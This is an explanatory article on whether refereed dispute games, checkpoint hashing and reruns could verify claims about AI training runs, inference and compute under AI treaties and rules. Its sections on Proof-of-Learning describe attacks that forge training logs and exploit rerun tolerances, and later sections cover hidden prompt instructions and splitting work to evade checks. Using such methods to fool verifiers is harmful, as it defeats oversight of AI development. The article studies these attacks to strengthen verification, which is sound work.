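# Whether Dispute Games Could Verify Claims About AI Training, Inference and Compute in AI Agreements

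## What AI agreements would need to check, and the idea of a dispute game

An agreement on artificial intelligence, whether a treaty between states or a rule that binds companies, sets conditions on what developers do with their computers. Verification means checking whether developers comply. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but the racks of identical chips in an AI data centre look much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

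Training is the long computation that produces a model. A program feeds data through the model and, at each step, slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Both use compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second need about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP.

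The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists claims that outsiders might want to verify, including claims about the properties of a training run, the uses of a model at inference time and the size of computing resources. For example, a company might claim that it trained a model with a stated program on a stated dataset, from which it had removed papers on engineering viruses. It might also claim that every answer its data centre sent out last month came from the model version that passed a safety test. A state might claim that no training run on its territory this year took more than 10^25 FLOP.

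The claim about compute is hard to verify because it covers everything the chips did, including undeclared work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a verifier has to establish both that models and outputs were produced as their developers declared and that there is no large undeclared use of compute, in either known or hidden data centres. They limit the task to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They also warn that proving a run's size would not show whether the size limit was sensible.

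### What current rules rely on

The best-known compute threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act. As quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Article 52 of the Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to include the information that demonstrates it. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported to it. Article 52 contains no procedure for an outsider to recompute the training compute figure.

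The figure is also an estimate. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers may calculate it from their hardware use or the model's architecture, as long as they document the method and stay within a 30% margin of error. A run that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be recorded as 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold but within the margin of error. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In the year before that, its AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Public debate has mostly been about the level of the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had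 not committed to updating it.

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of these layers concerns the amount of compute a company used. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way to enforce it.

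The companies have since set deadlines. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that each company is to hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor with enough access could in principle rerun part of a company's training to check whether the company had described it truthfully, but neither the accord nor the new deadlines call for that.

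The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closer in wording. Nine heads of state or government signed it, including those of France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name verification as an urgent priority, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. They do not use the word again, and they never mention compute. Developers promise mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training. They also agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". These evaluators test how a finished model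 behaves, which tells them little about how the developer made it or what else the developer's chips were doing.

So checking the claims that matter here still depends on trusting whoever makes them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board made the same criticism of earlier rules in the EU, the US and China, saying that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Governments have not simply demanded the data because, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*, states fear exposing weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. A usable method has to let an outsider check a computation without receiving all of it.

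### Fingerprints, commitments and trees

Such methods begin with the hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, whether the file holds one sentence or a whole model. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file without containing it.

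To make a commitment, a developer hands over the hash of a file and keeps the file itself. If a question comes up months later, the developer produces the file and the other side hashes it. Any change to the file since the commitment would make the new hash differ from the original. If a rival could guess the data, the developer adds a long random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, if the developer had committed to the number of chips in a building, for example, a rival could hash every number up to a million and see which one matched.

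A commitment stops a developer from changing its log later, but it doesn't make the log true. Harack's proposal deals with this by having the hardware that runs the work generate the commitments, in a way the other side has reason to believe. Without some such link between the chips and the log, a developer could commit to a false log from the start.

A developer can also use a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, to commit to a very long record and later reveal a small part of it. The developer cuts the record into pieces and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The root commits the developer to every piece. To show that one piece belongs to the record, the developer reveals that piece and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and anyone can recompute the root from those.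 This takes three extra hashes for a record of eight pieces and twenty for a record of a million, and the other pieces stay private.

### Finding the step where two answers part

In a dispute about a computation, the prover is the party whose claim is disputed, such as a company that reports a training run. The challenger has rerun the work and got a different answer. The referee decides which of them is wrong, and may have far less computing power than either.

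The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum showed in 2011 how such a weak referee could do this, building on earlier theoretical work on refereed games by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. They called their model refereed delegation and intended it for cloud computing, where a client wants the result of a long program that it cannot run itself. If the client uses one server, it has to trust that server. If it uses two or more, it accepts the answer when they agree and queries them when they disagree, until it can tell which answer is correct. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest, and it does not need to know in advance which one.

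A program moves through a chain of states, and a fixed rule f determines each state from the one before. The prover claims the states p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, and the challenger claims c₀, c₁, …, cₙ. They agree on the starting state (p₀ = c₀) but not on the final one (pₙ ≠ cₙ), so there must be a first step i where they agree on state i − 1 but disagree on state i. Since f allows only one successor to the state they share, at least one of them has broken the rule at that step, and the referee can find out who by applying f once.

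For example, the computation could be the sum of the eight numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The state is the running total, and each step adds the next number. The prover reports a total of 41, and the challenger reports 31.

| Step | Number added | Prover's total | Challenger's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
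| 5 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 | 33 | 23 |
| 7 | 2 | 35 | 25 |
| 8 | 6 | 41 | 31 |

The referee does not see this table. It asks both parties for their total after step 4, the halfway point. Both answer 9, so their disagreement must start later. It then asks for the total after step 6, and the prover answers 33 while the other party answers 23. Both answer 14 for step 5, so the disagreement starts at step 6. The referee adds 14 and 9, gets 23, and rules against the prover.

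That took three questions and one addition. The method saves little work with eight numbers, but each doubling of the computation adds only one question, so a program with a trillion steps needs about forty. If two chains diverge, agree again and then diverge a second time, the halving may find the second divergence instead of the first. This doesn't matter, because a single wrong step is enough to show that a chain is wrong.

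The referee also has to confirm that the sixth number is 9, and the Merkle tree makes this possible. Before the game starts, both parties accept the root of a tree over the eight inputs. When the dispute reaches step 6, one of them reveals the sixth input and its three neighbouring hashes, which the referee checks against the root. In a real program, the parties also use hashes to check the program's states. The state of a training run is a checkpoint, which contains the model's saved weights and the working memory of the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights. A large model's checkpoint runs to terabytes, so the parties compare hashes of their states and reveal only the fragment that the disputed step touches. The Verde protocol applies the game to neural networks in this way.

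The game relies on at least one party having done the sum correctly. A ruling against the prover does not prove the challenger right, because the challenger may have made its own mistake at step 7 and the game would end before anybody noticed. Worse, if both parties report 41, through collusion or because they share a faulty program, no dispute arises and the wrong total stands.

### Dispute games and sampled audits

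When writers on AI governance propose to check a developer's work by re-execution (running it again), they often mean a sampled audit, or something close to it, rather than a dispute game. One verifier picks pieces of the record, reruns them and compares the results, and nobody submits a rival answer to the whole computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier reruns part of the declared work in a facility that all sides trust not to leak, and the data centre's operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues likewise include partial re-execution in one of their six layers of verification. In Harack's design, a single verifier runs its checks in a neutral data centre under the oversight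 of both sides.

Audits and dispute games differ in who does the work and how certain the result is. An auditor who reran two of the eight additions at random would find the false one a quarter of the time. The challenger in the dispute game was certain to find it, but had to add up all eight numbers. For a frontier training run, the challenger would need the prover's program and data, and a second data centre running for months. It is hard to imagine rival states allowing this, which probably explains why most governance proposals settle for audits. Even audits need mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

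Still, an audit can turn into a dispute. Suppose the verifier reruns an hour of training and its result does not match the log. The verifier accuses the developer of lying, and the developer replies that the verifier's machines are faulty or that the verifier wants to embarrass it. The two sides now have different results for the same computation, from a starting point both accept, so the halving procedure can narrow their disagreement to one step that a third party can check. Dispute games may be more useful to AI agreements for settling contested audits than for replacing audits.

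### Six conditions

A game that works for eight numbers works for an AI data centre only under six conditions, each of which the sum helps illustrate. The claim must be checkable, which means it must be a statement about a program and its inputs, such as "these eight numbers add up to 31", rather than one like "this model is safe". The record must be complete, because arguing over eight listed numbers won't reveal a ninth that the prover left out. Honest reruns must agree exactly, because otherwise two honest parties will get different results at some step and the game will find one of them at fault.

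Someone honest has to rerun the computation, and someone has to pay for it. Both sides have to accept the referee, which is much harder when the loser faces sanctions than when the dispute is over 14 plus 9. Finally, secrets have to stay safe. The referee in the addition example saw several running totals and one input, which in a real case could be fragments of a model's weights and training data.

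## How a dispute over a training run would be settled, step by step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed their game for ordinary processors. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the game's state as everything in the machine's memory, the state's hash as the root of a Merkle tree, and each step as one processor instruction. A large training run contains more than 10^25 operations. Fewer than ninety halvings would find a disputed one if the operations ran in a single sequence, but AI chips perform thousands at once. The parties would also have to hash hundreds of billions of numbers at every point the referee asked about.

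*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using larger units in the game. The referee first finds the training step at which the two parties' records diverge, and then the operator within that step. An operator is one mathematical operation on whole arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices.

### What the parties fix before training

Both parties have to run the same program from the same starting point, or they will get different results even if neither cheats. In Verde, the client who orders the work specifies the neural network, its starting weights, the training data and settings such as the optimizer and the batch size, which is the amount of data the program processes in one step. The network is specified as a computational graph, a diagram in which each node is an operator and the arrows show where its inputs come from. Training programs also use random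 numbers, for example to shuffle the data. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, or starting value, so the parties must also agree on the seeds.

Under an AI agreement the developer would write its own program, so it would have to commit to all of this before training started. Otherwise, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) explain in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a dishonest developer could wait until after training to pick starting weights already close to the finished model, then invent a short history connecting the two. It could also choose the order of the data afterwards, or make data up, to assemble batches that push the weights in the direction it wants. Choi and colleagues therefore have developers fix the data order and the seed for the starting weights in advance.

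Real runs don't follow a plan fixed on the first day, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a model with 405 billion parameters (weights), reports that during training the team added non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back on data that had turned out to be poor. The team also lengthened the texts in six stages, moving on only when tests showed that the model had adapted. To get the final pre-trained model, it averaged several checkpoints.

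A dispute game could handle such changes if the developer committed to each one, and to the step at which it took effect, before reaching that step. The averaging would be one more operation in the program. But a developer that forgot to log a change would lose the dispute even if it was honest.

### Phase 1: finding the training step

Each party saves and hashes N checkpoints, spread evenly over the run. Hashing after every step would be impractical. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer memory of a model with 8 billion parameters, which would add up to 174 days over a million steps.

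If the final hashes differ, both parties send the referee their N hashes. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree, and both parties rerun the training from there to the next checkpoint, where they differ, this time saving N checkpoints along the way. They repeat this process until the disputed stretch is one step long. Each round divides the stretch by N, rather than by two as in the addition game. This is faster because sending a hundred short hashes at once takes less time than answering, one after another, the seven questions that would narrow the stretch about as much.

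The first rerun covers 1/N of the training run, the next covers 1/N² of it, and so on. The total is at most

S = 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …

Multiplying both sides by N gives NS = 1 + S, so S = 1/(N − 1). With 20 checkpoints per level, each party reruns at most 5.3% of the run, and with 100 checkpoints about 1%. More checkpoints reduce rerunning but require more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would take a few hundred gigabytes at N = 20 and a few terabytes at N = 100.

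### Phase 2: finding the operator

For a large model, rerunning even one step takes far more memory than a weak referee has, so the two parties rerun the disputed step themselves and record every operator. The record covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions; the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change; and the optimizer's update of the weights. Each entry names the operator, lists the nodes it receives inputs from and sends outputs to, and gives the hashes of its input and output arrays.

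Each party hashes its records and sends the referee the hashes in the order of the graph. The referee finds the first operator for which the hashes differ and asks each party to reveal its record for that operator.

Verde prevents a dishonest party from changing its account between the phases by defining a checkpoint's hash as the root of a Merkle tree built over the operator records of the step that led to the checkpoint. In phase 2, the referee recomputes the root from each party's list and checks that it matches the hash that party sent in phase 1. The drawback is that a party has to hash all the intermediate results, not only the weights, on every step it logs.

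### How the referee decides

Suppose a developer declares that it removed papers on engineering viruses from its training data, but secretly trains on a batch of them at step 437,512. The challenger trains on the declared data, so its weights differ from the developer's from that step on. The referee now has two conflicting records of a single operator, and they can conflict in three ways.

The parties may disagree about the structure of the graph, for instance because one has inserted an extra operation or connected an input to the wrong node. The referee settles this by looking at the graph that both accepted before training.

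The two parties may disagree about the hash of an input. If the input comes from the dataset or from the checkpoint at the start of the step, the referee asks both parties for a Merkle proof that it belongs there, and only the honest party can produce one. If the input comes from another operator, that operator is earlier in the list, where the parties still agree, so the referee opens that operator's record and checks which of the two hashes is in it.

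They may instead agree on the operator and its inputs but disagree about the output. This is the only case in which the referee has to calculate anything. It obtains the inputs, runs the operator and compares the result with the two claims.

The developer in the example is caught whichever batch it records. If it records the batch it used, it cannot prove that the batch belongs to the declared dataset. If it records the declared batch instead, its next output does not follow from that input, and the referee can detect the mismatch by running one operator.

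The same approach works for inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for two servers that return different answers to the same query. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

### What the protocol guarantees

Arun and colleagues' guarantee is that if k parties claim k different outputs and one of them is honest, the referee accepts the honest party's output and obtains proof that each of the other k − 1 outputs is wrong. With more than two parties, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The guarantee depends on bitwise reproducibility, which means that honest runs of the same program give exactly the same bits.

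If all k parties are dishonest, the referee catches k − 1 of them, finds no proof against the last one, and accepts its output even though that output is also wrong. In a dispute between two dishonest parties, the referee therefore accepts the false result of whichever one exposes the other.

The parties also have to keep answering. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a similar scheme in which a prover fails the audit if it doesn't reveal a requested hash within a set time. A judge can also penalise a challenger for a false alarm.

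A ruling shows that a step is wrong, but not why. Chips occasionally return a wrong number without warning, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3. If such an error stayed in the record unnoticed, an honest developer would lose to an honest challenger. The parties to an agreement would therefore need more than one lost game before treating the loser as a cheat.

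Winning a dispute also doesn't show whether the model is any good. *Verde Verification System In Production*, a post by Gensyn, the company that developed the protocol, compares the result to the signature on a cheque, which confirms who signed the cheque but not that it will clear.

### A run of a million steps

Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is a good example because the company published the figures. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on up to 16,384 chips. Meta planned the run for 1.2 million steps, rounded down here to a million. In this hypothetical dispute, each party saves 100 checkpoints per level, and the developer cheats at step 437,512.

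| Stage | Hashes agree after step | Hashes differ after step | Work still in dispute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final results | 0 | 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Round 1 | 430,000 | 440,000 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Round 2 | 437,500 | 437,600 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Round 3 | 437,511 | 437,512 | 4 × 10^19 |

Three rounds are enough to find the disputed step. Each party reruns 10,000 steps after the first round, 100 after the second, and the disputed step for phase 2. The total is 10,101 steps, or 1.01% of the run. Meta reports that each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, so each step would take roughly six seconds. On the original 16,384 chips, the reruns would take about 17 hours, compared with about ten weeks for the whole run.

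A checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, four for the weight and eight for two running averages that a common type of optimizer keeps. For 405 billion parameters this comes to 4.9 terabytes, so 100 checkpoints take about 490 terabytes, or about 0.2% of the 240,000 terabytes that Meta's storage system for the run held. In each round, the referee receives 100 hashes of 32 bytes from each party, which is 3,200 bytes, or about a page of text.

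The referee's calculation is small. The biggest matrices in the model's layers measure 16,384 by 53,248. Applying one of them to a text of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations, which one of Meta's chips would finish in less than a twentieth of a second. Arun and colleagues note that the parties can split an operator into smaller ones and continue the game. Each number in the output of this multiplication is the sum of 16,384 products. If the parties narrow their dispute to one such number, the referee needs only 131 kilobytes of data and about 33,000 multiplications and additions, which any phone can do. The referee also needs to see only 16,384 of the model's 405 billion weights.

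Nobody has played the dispute game at this scale. Arun and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on one chip at a time. They used RepOps, a library they wrote that makes different chips give identical results but slows the computation somewhat. They left runs on many chips to future work.

### The cost of having a challenger

The 1% is in addition to the challenger's own full run. In the example, that run takes another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and ten more weeks on a second set of 16,384 chips, even if the developer told the truth.

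The scheme from Srivastava and colleagues also has an auditor repeat the whole training run, but only when a client notices something suspicious about a model and asks the auditor to challenge the company that trained it. This makes sense for the small models they tested, the largest of which had 117 million parameters. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that wanted to check every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

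### Rerunning one interval instead

Gensyn describes a variant that requires less computation. The developer trains the model alone and commits to its checkpoints. A random draw then selects one interval between two checkpoints, and the challenger reruns only that interval. In the example, the interval is 10,000 steps long, so the challenger's work falls from 101% of the run to about 1%. If the results differ, the parties play the two remaining rounds of the dispute game.

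The draw has to come after the commitment, or the developer could train honestly in the chosen interval and cheat everywhere else. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking the training runs that scientists report, bases its draw on a value that does not exist yet when the scientist commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. To save storage, the scientist commits to each epoch's checkpoints at the end of that epoch (one pass through the training data), keeps those that the draw selects and deletes the rest.

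Like any sampled audit, this one can miss cheating. A developer that cheated throughout half of the run has a 50% chance of being caught, but one that trained on a single forbidden batch has a 1% chance. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the run itself will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This matters more for claims about data than for claims about compute, because a few hundred papers on viruses would fit into one step, while a developer skipping a large part of its declared training would have to falsify many intervals.

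Gensyn makes up for the low odds of catching a cheat with penalties. If a cheat gains G when it succeeds and loses P when the challenger catches it, a 1% risk of being caught deters it only if P is more than 99 times G. A company that rents out computing power can put down a deposit that large for a small job, but it is much harder to see what a state could deposit that would be worth 99 times a military advantage.

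*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) develops the variant for companies that pay others to adapt a model to their needs, and lists its assumptions. Most members of the committee that reruns the selected intervals must be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest party. The company that did the training must keep its evidence available, and the scheme does not keep data private during a dispute. Everyone involved must act to maximise their expected payoff. Under those conditions, the whole system adds 14.3% to the compute needed for training.

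### Why Proof-of-Learning failed

Logging checkpoints and rerunning a few stretches is an older idea than Verde. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that it had done the training. The owner logs the weights at regular intervals and the data used in between. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and accepts them if its weights end up close enough to the logged ones. It can't demand an exact match because different chips round numbers differently. To save work, it checks only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each epoch, on the assumption that a forger would need big jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a log would take at least as much work as honest training.

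Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a way to invent a series of weights and then alter the training data until each step appeared to produce the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this attack worked only under lenient settings, but they also found better attacks. Their team included all seven people who had proposed the original scheme.

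One of their attacks exploits the tolerance for small differences. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen model, logs points along it as checkpoints and declares a learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) close to zero. Each logged change is then so small that the verifier's rerun always lands within the tolerance. This attack takes almost no computation and works even if the verifier checks every interval. The other attack exploits the choice of intervals. If the verifier checks the five largest changes in each epoch, the forger produces five large changes through real training and invents the rest.

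Verde closes both gaps. The parties compare hashes, so a rerun that only comes close to the next checkpoint counts as a mismatch, and the forger cannot pick a convenient learning rate afterward. A full rerun checks every interval, and a random draw at least stops the forger from influencing which intervals are checked. Proof-of-Learning was also designed only to stop forgers who wanted to spend less on computing than the original training had cost, but a state that wanted to hide what it had trained might be willing to spend more.

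Later work supports the case for exact comparison. In a data forging attack, a developer replaces a batch in its log with different data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, so that it can deny having used the original. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors left by existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest reruns. They also cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing methods cannot produce an exact match. But they consider it unrealistic to always require an exact match, because the verifier may not have the original hardware and software.

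Su and colleagues show that a tolerance can work if the verifier sets it more carefully. They rerun honest training on different chips, measure how far the results drift apart, and reject anything outside that range. They compare the gradients, the adjustments that the training program calculates for each weight, because differences in the gradients can fade by the time they reach the weights. Their method caught every attack they tried, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, while Proof-of-Learning missed some when the verifier reran one step at a time. But they tested only the attacks they thought of, whereas Verde's guarantee holds against any false record, provided that honest reruns match to the last bit.

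## Which claims about a workload re-execution can settle

A rerun that matches the record to the last bit establishes that the program, run on the given inputs, produces the recorded output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) writes such a claim as f(x) = y. For a language model, f covers the weights, the software versions, the hardware and how the work is divided among the chips. The verifier must also know how many requests the chips processed together, because that can change the last digits of the result.

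A match doesn't show that the chips did nothing else that day, which compute accounting would have to check. It also doesn't show what the program was for. The referee in the addition game could confirm that eight numbers add up to 31 without knowing whether they counted missiles or chairs. To use reruns, the parties to an agreement have to translate each rule into statements of the form f(x) = y, and they may disagree about the translation even when every hash matches.

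*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this translation for a proposed processor that would monitor AI chips. The processor would issue receipts for what data the chips processed and how, then combine them into more abstract claims about the work. To keep the details private, it would have to do this automatically. The claims below are ordered roughly by how much human judgment they need, starting with the least.

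| Claim | What the developer commits to | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model by a stated procedure | Program, starting weights, data order, seeds, checkpoints | Whether the program is an acceptable one |
| A reply came from an approved model | Weights, surrounding software, full input, reply | Which models and uses to approve |
| A job was inference and not training | Permitted programs and weights, or a record of each job's input and output | What counts as training |
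| The developer left certain data out | The whole dataset and a filter program | Whether the filter recognises all such data |
| The developer followed a safety rule | The test, the pass mark and the model tested | Whether passing the test makes the model safe |
| The model performs as claimed | The model and the test questions | Whether the questions represent real use |

### Procedures and replies

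Verde can settle the first claim if a challenger reruns the whole training run. If a verifier reruns only a sample, a developer may be able to pass with a spoof, a false record built to survive the check. Baker and colleagues give the example of joining parts of different training runs and presenting them as one run. No honest rerun would reproduce an interval where the record switches from one run to another, but a small sample will probably miss that interval.

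Three constraints have been suggested to make spoofs harder to build. Compute accounting can limit how much computing power a developer has left for making them. The verifier can require training code to have the structure of gradient descent, the standard training method. Someone has to read the code to check this, but both sides can do that before training starts. The verifier can also require a declared training history for any model that serves many users.

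Replies are easier to check because each takes little computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides both training and inference into blocks and has the provider commit to the state at each boundary. A client can then rerun any block without rerunning the others, or rerun several at once on different machines.

Deciding what counts as the approved model is harder. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses undisclosed interventions that AI companies make at inference time. For example, a company could serve the approved weights but add a hidden instruction to every prompt. If it left the instruction out of the record, a rerun would give a different reply and expose the omission. If it recorded the instruction, the rerun would match, and somebody would have to decide whether the agreement allowed the instruction. Forethought suggests a "system spec" that describes how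 a company's AI systems behave as a whole. An agreement's list of approved models would also need to describe whole systems.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* goes further and proposes to check both the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task) and what the model is used for. A rerun could confirm that an approved model wrote a particular piece of attack code, but not whether the person who asked for it was a criminal or a security engineer testing their own network.

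### Telling training from inference

If an agreement restricts training but lets data centres keep serving customers, the verifier has to distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that this is difficult at the chip level because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Each training step begins with a forward pass, and inference consists entirely of forward passes.

The verifier could try to read the program instead. But by Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its results have a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

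The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program will ever deliver a trained model. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, discards the result, then trains a small model and delivers it. The new program delivers a model exactly when Q finishes. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore determine whether Q ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

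The theorem is less of an obstacle to an agreement than it sounds, because it concerns arbitrary programs with unlimited time. The jobs in a data centre's log have already finished, and a verifier can refuse any program it doesn't understand. The practical problem is that a developer may disguise its code or invent a training method that the verifier doesn't recognise.

An approved list avoids this problem. The parties agree on a set of inference programs and model weights, and the verifier reruns a sample of the data centre's outputs to check whether they came from a listed program and model. If they didn't, the operator has broken the rule, and nobody needs to work out what the other program was doing. But reviewers have to approve every new model and every faster version of the serving software before it can be used. Companies change both often, and the reviewers would see code that developers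 want to keep from their rivals.

### Limits on each job

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, look for a way to rule out frontier training without making developers reveal confidential information. They define a property called compartmentalization, which they argue inference has naturally and frontier training cannot have. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if its operator can divide the traffic into pairs, each with one input and one output, such that:

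- every input is smaller than a limit *a*;
- every output is smaller than a limit *b*;
- computing each output from its input takes no more than *c* operations.

The operator commits in advance to the model's weights and the inference code, which do not count as input. The verifier then samples input-output pairs and has the operator reproduce each output from the committed model and the recorded input, within the compute limit. The verifier can check the results against commitments to the traffic without reading the program.

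Suppose *a* and *b* are one megabyte and *c* is 10^18 operations. Those limits would allow Meta's 405-billion-parameter model to handle a conversation of 100,000 tokens. One training step of the same model took about 4 × 10^19 operations, forty times the limit. The developer could split the step into smaller jobs, but each job would need the latest weights, which the commitment does not cover because they change at every step. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, 810,000 times the input limit. Each job would also have to output an adjustment for every weight, which would exceed the output limit by about the same factor.

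Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to evade them. This is a strong claim because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but doesn't use reruns. Devices would limit the traffic of each group of chips to a rate high enough for inference but too low for frontier training, and a router would send each customer's request to a random group.

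### Inference only, or limited training too

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, inference accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or about 77%.

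Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference depend on whether companies use it mainly to serve customers or as part of training inside the lab. As an example of the second, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of an earlier model, o1, to help train o3. A rerun could confirm that o1 had produced a given answer, but not whether OpenAI would later train on that answer.

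This complicates a debate about what to verify first. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to slow the most advanced AI. Plan A would begin with inference-only verification, which checks that monitored chips run only inference, and only with permitted models, and would add verified training later.

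In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, published on 1 December, Lui (2026) warned against putting all or most technical and political bets on the first stage, inference-only verification. She considers training verification, such as checking that a run stays below a FLOP limit, arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue. She does not want work on inference-only verification to stop, and she does not argue for going straight to training verification. Her position differs from Plan A mainly on how much effort the second stage should get now.

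A practical argument supports Plan A's order. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools are not ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Their customers pay for inference, and its short jobs are much easier to rerun than a training run.

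Reinforcement learning is a reason to share Lui's caution. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that inference-only rules may not slow training much if a developer can generate the model's attempts under those rules and do the rest of the training in secret. A list of approved models helps only if the checks are strict enough to catch unapproved versions, since the developer would have to keep replacing the model as it learned. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying a run's total FLOP, or the share of compute spent on training, would also provide too little information to catch covert development.

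What an agreement allows also affects how useful dispute games would be. If it allows only inference, most disputes will be about single replies, which a third party with the right hardware can rerun in full. If it allows limited training, the parties may contest a run that lasted months, and narrowing the dispute to one operator in the computation saves the third party a great deal of work.

### Data left out and safety rules followed

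A rerun can expose a batch from outside the committed dataset, as in the earlier example of the papers on engineering viruses. To show that the dataset itself contains no such papers, the parties also need to agree on a filter, a program that flags them. The claim that the filter flagged nothing also has the form f(x) = y, so a dispute game can settle it.

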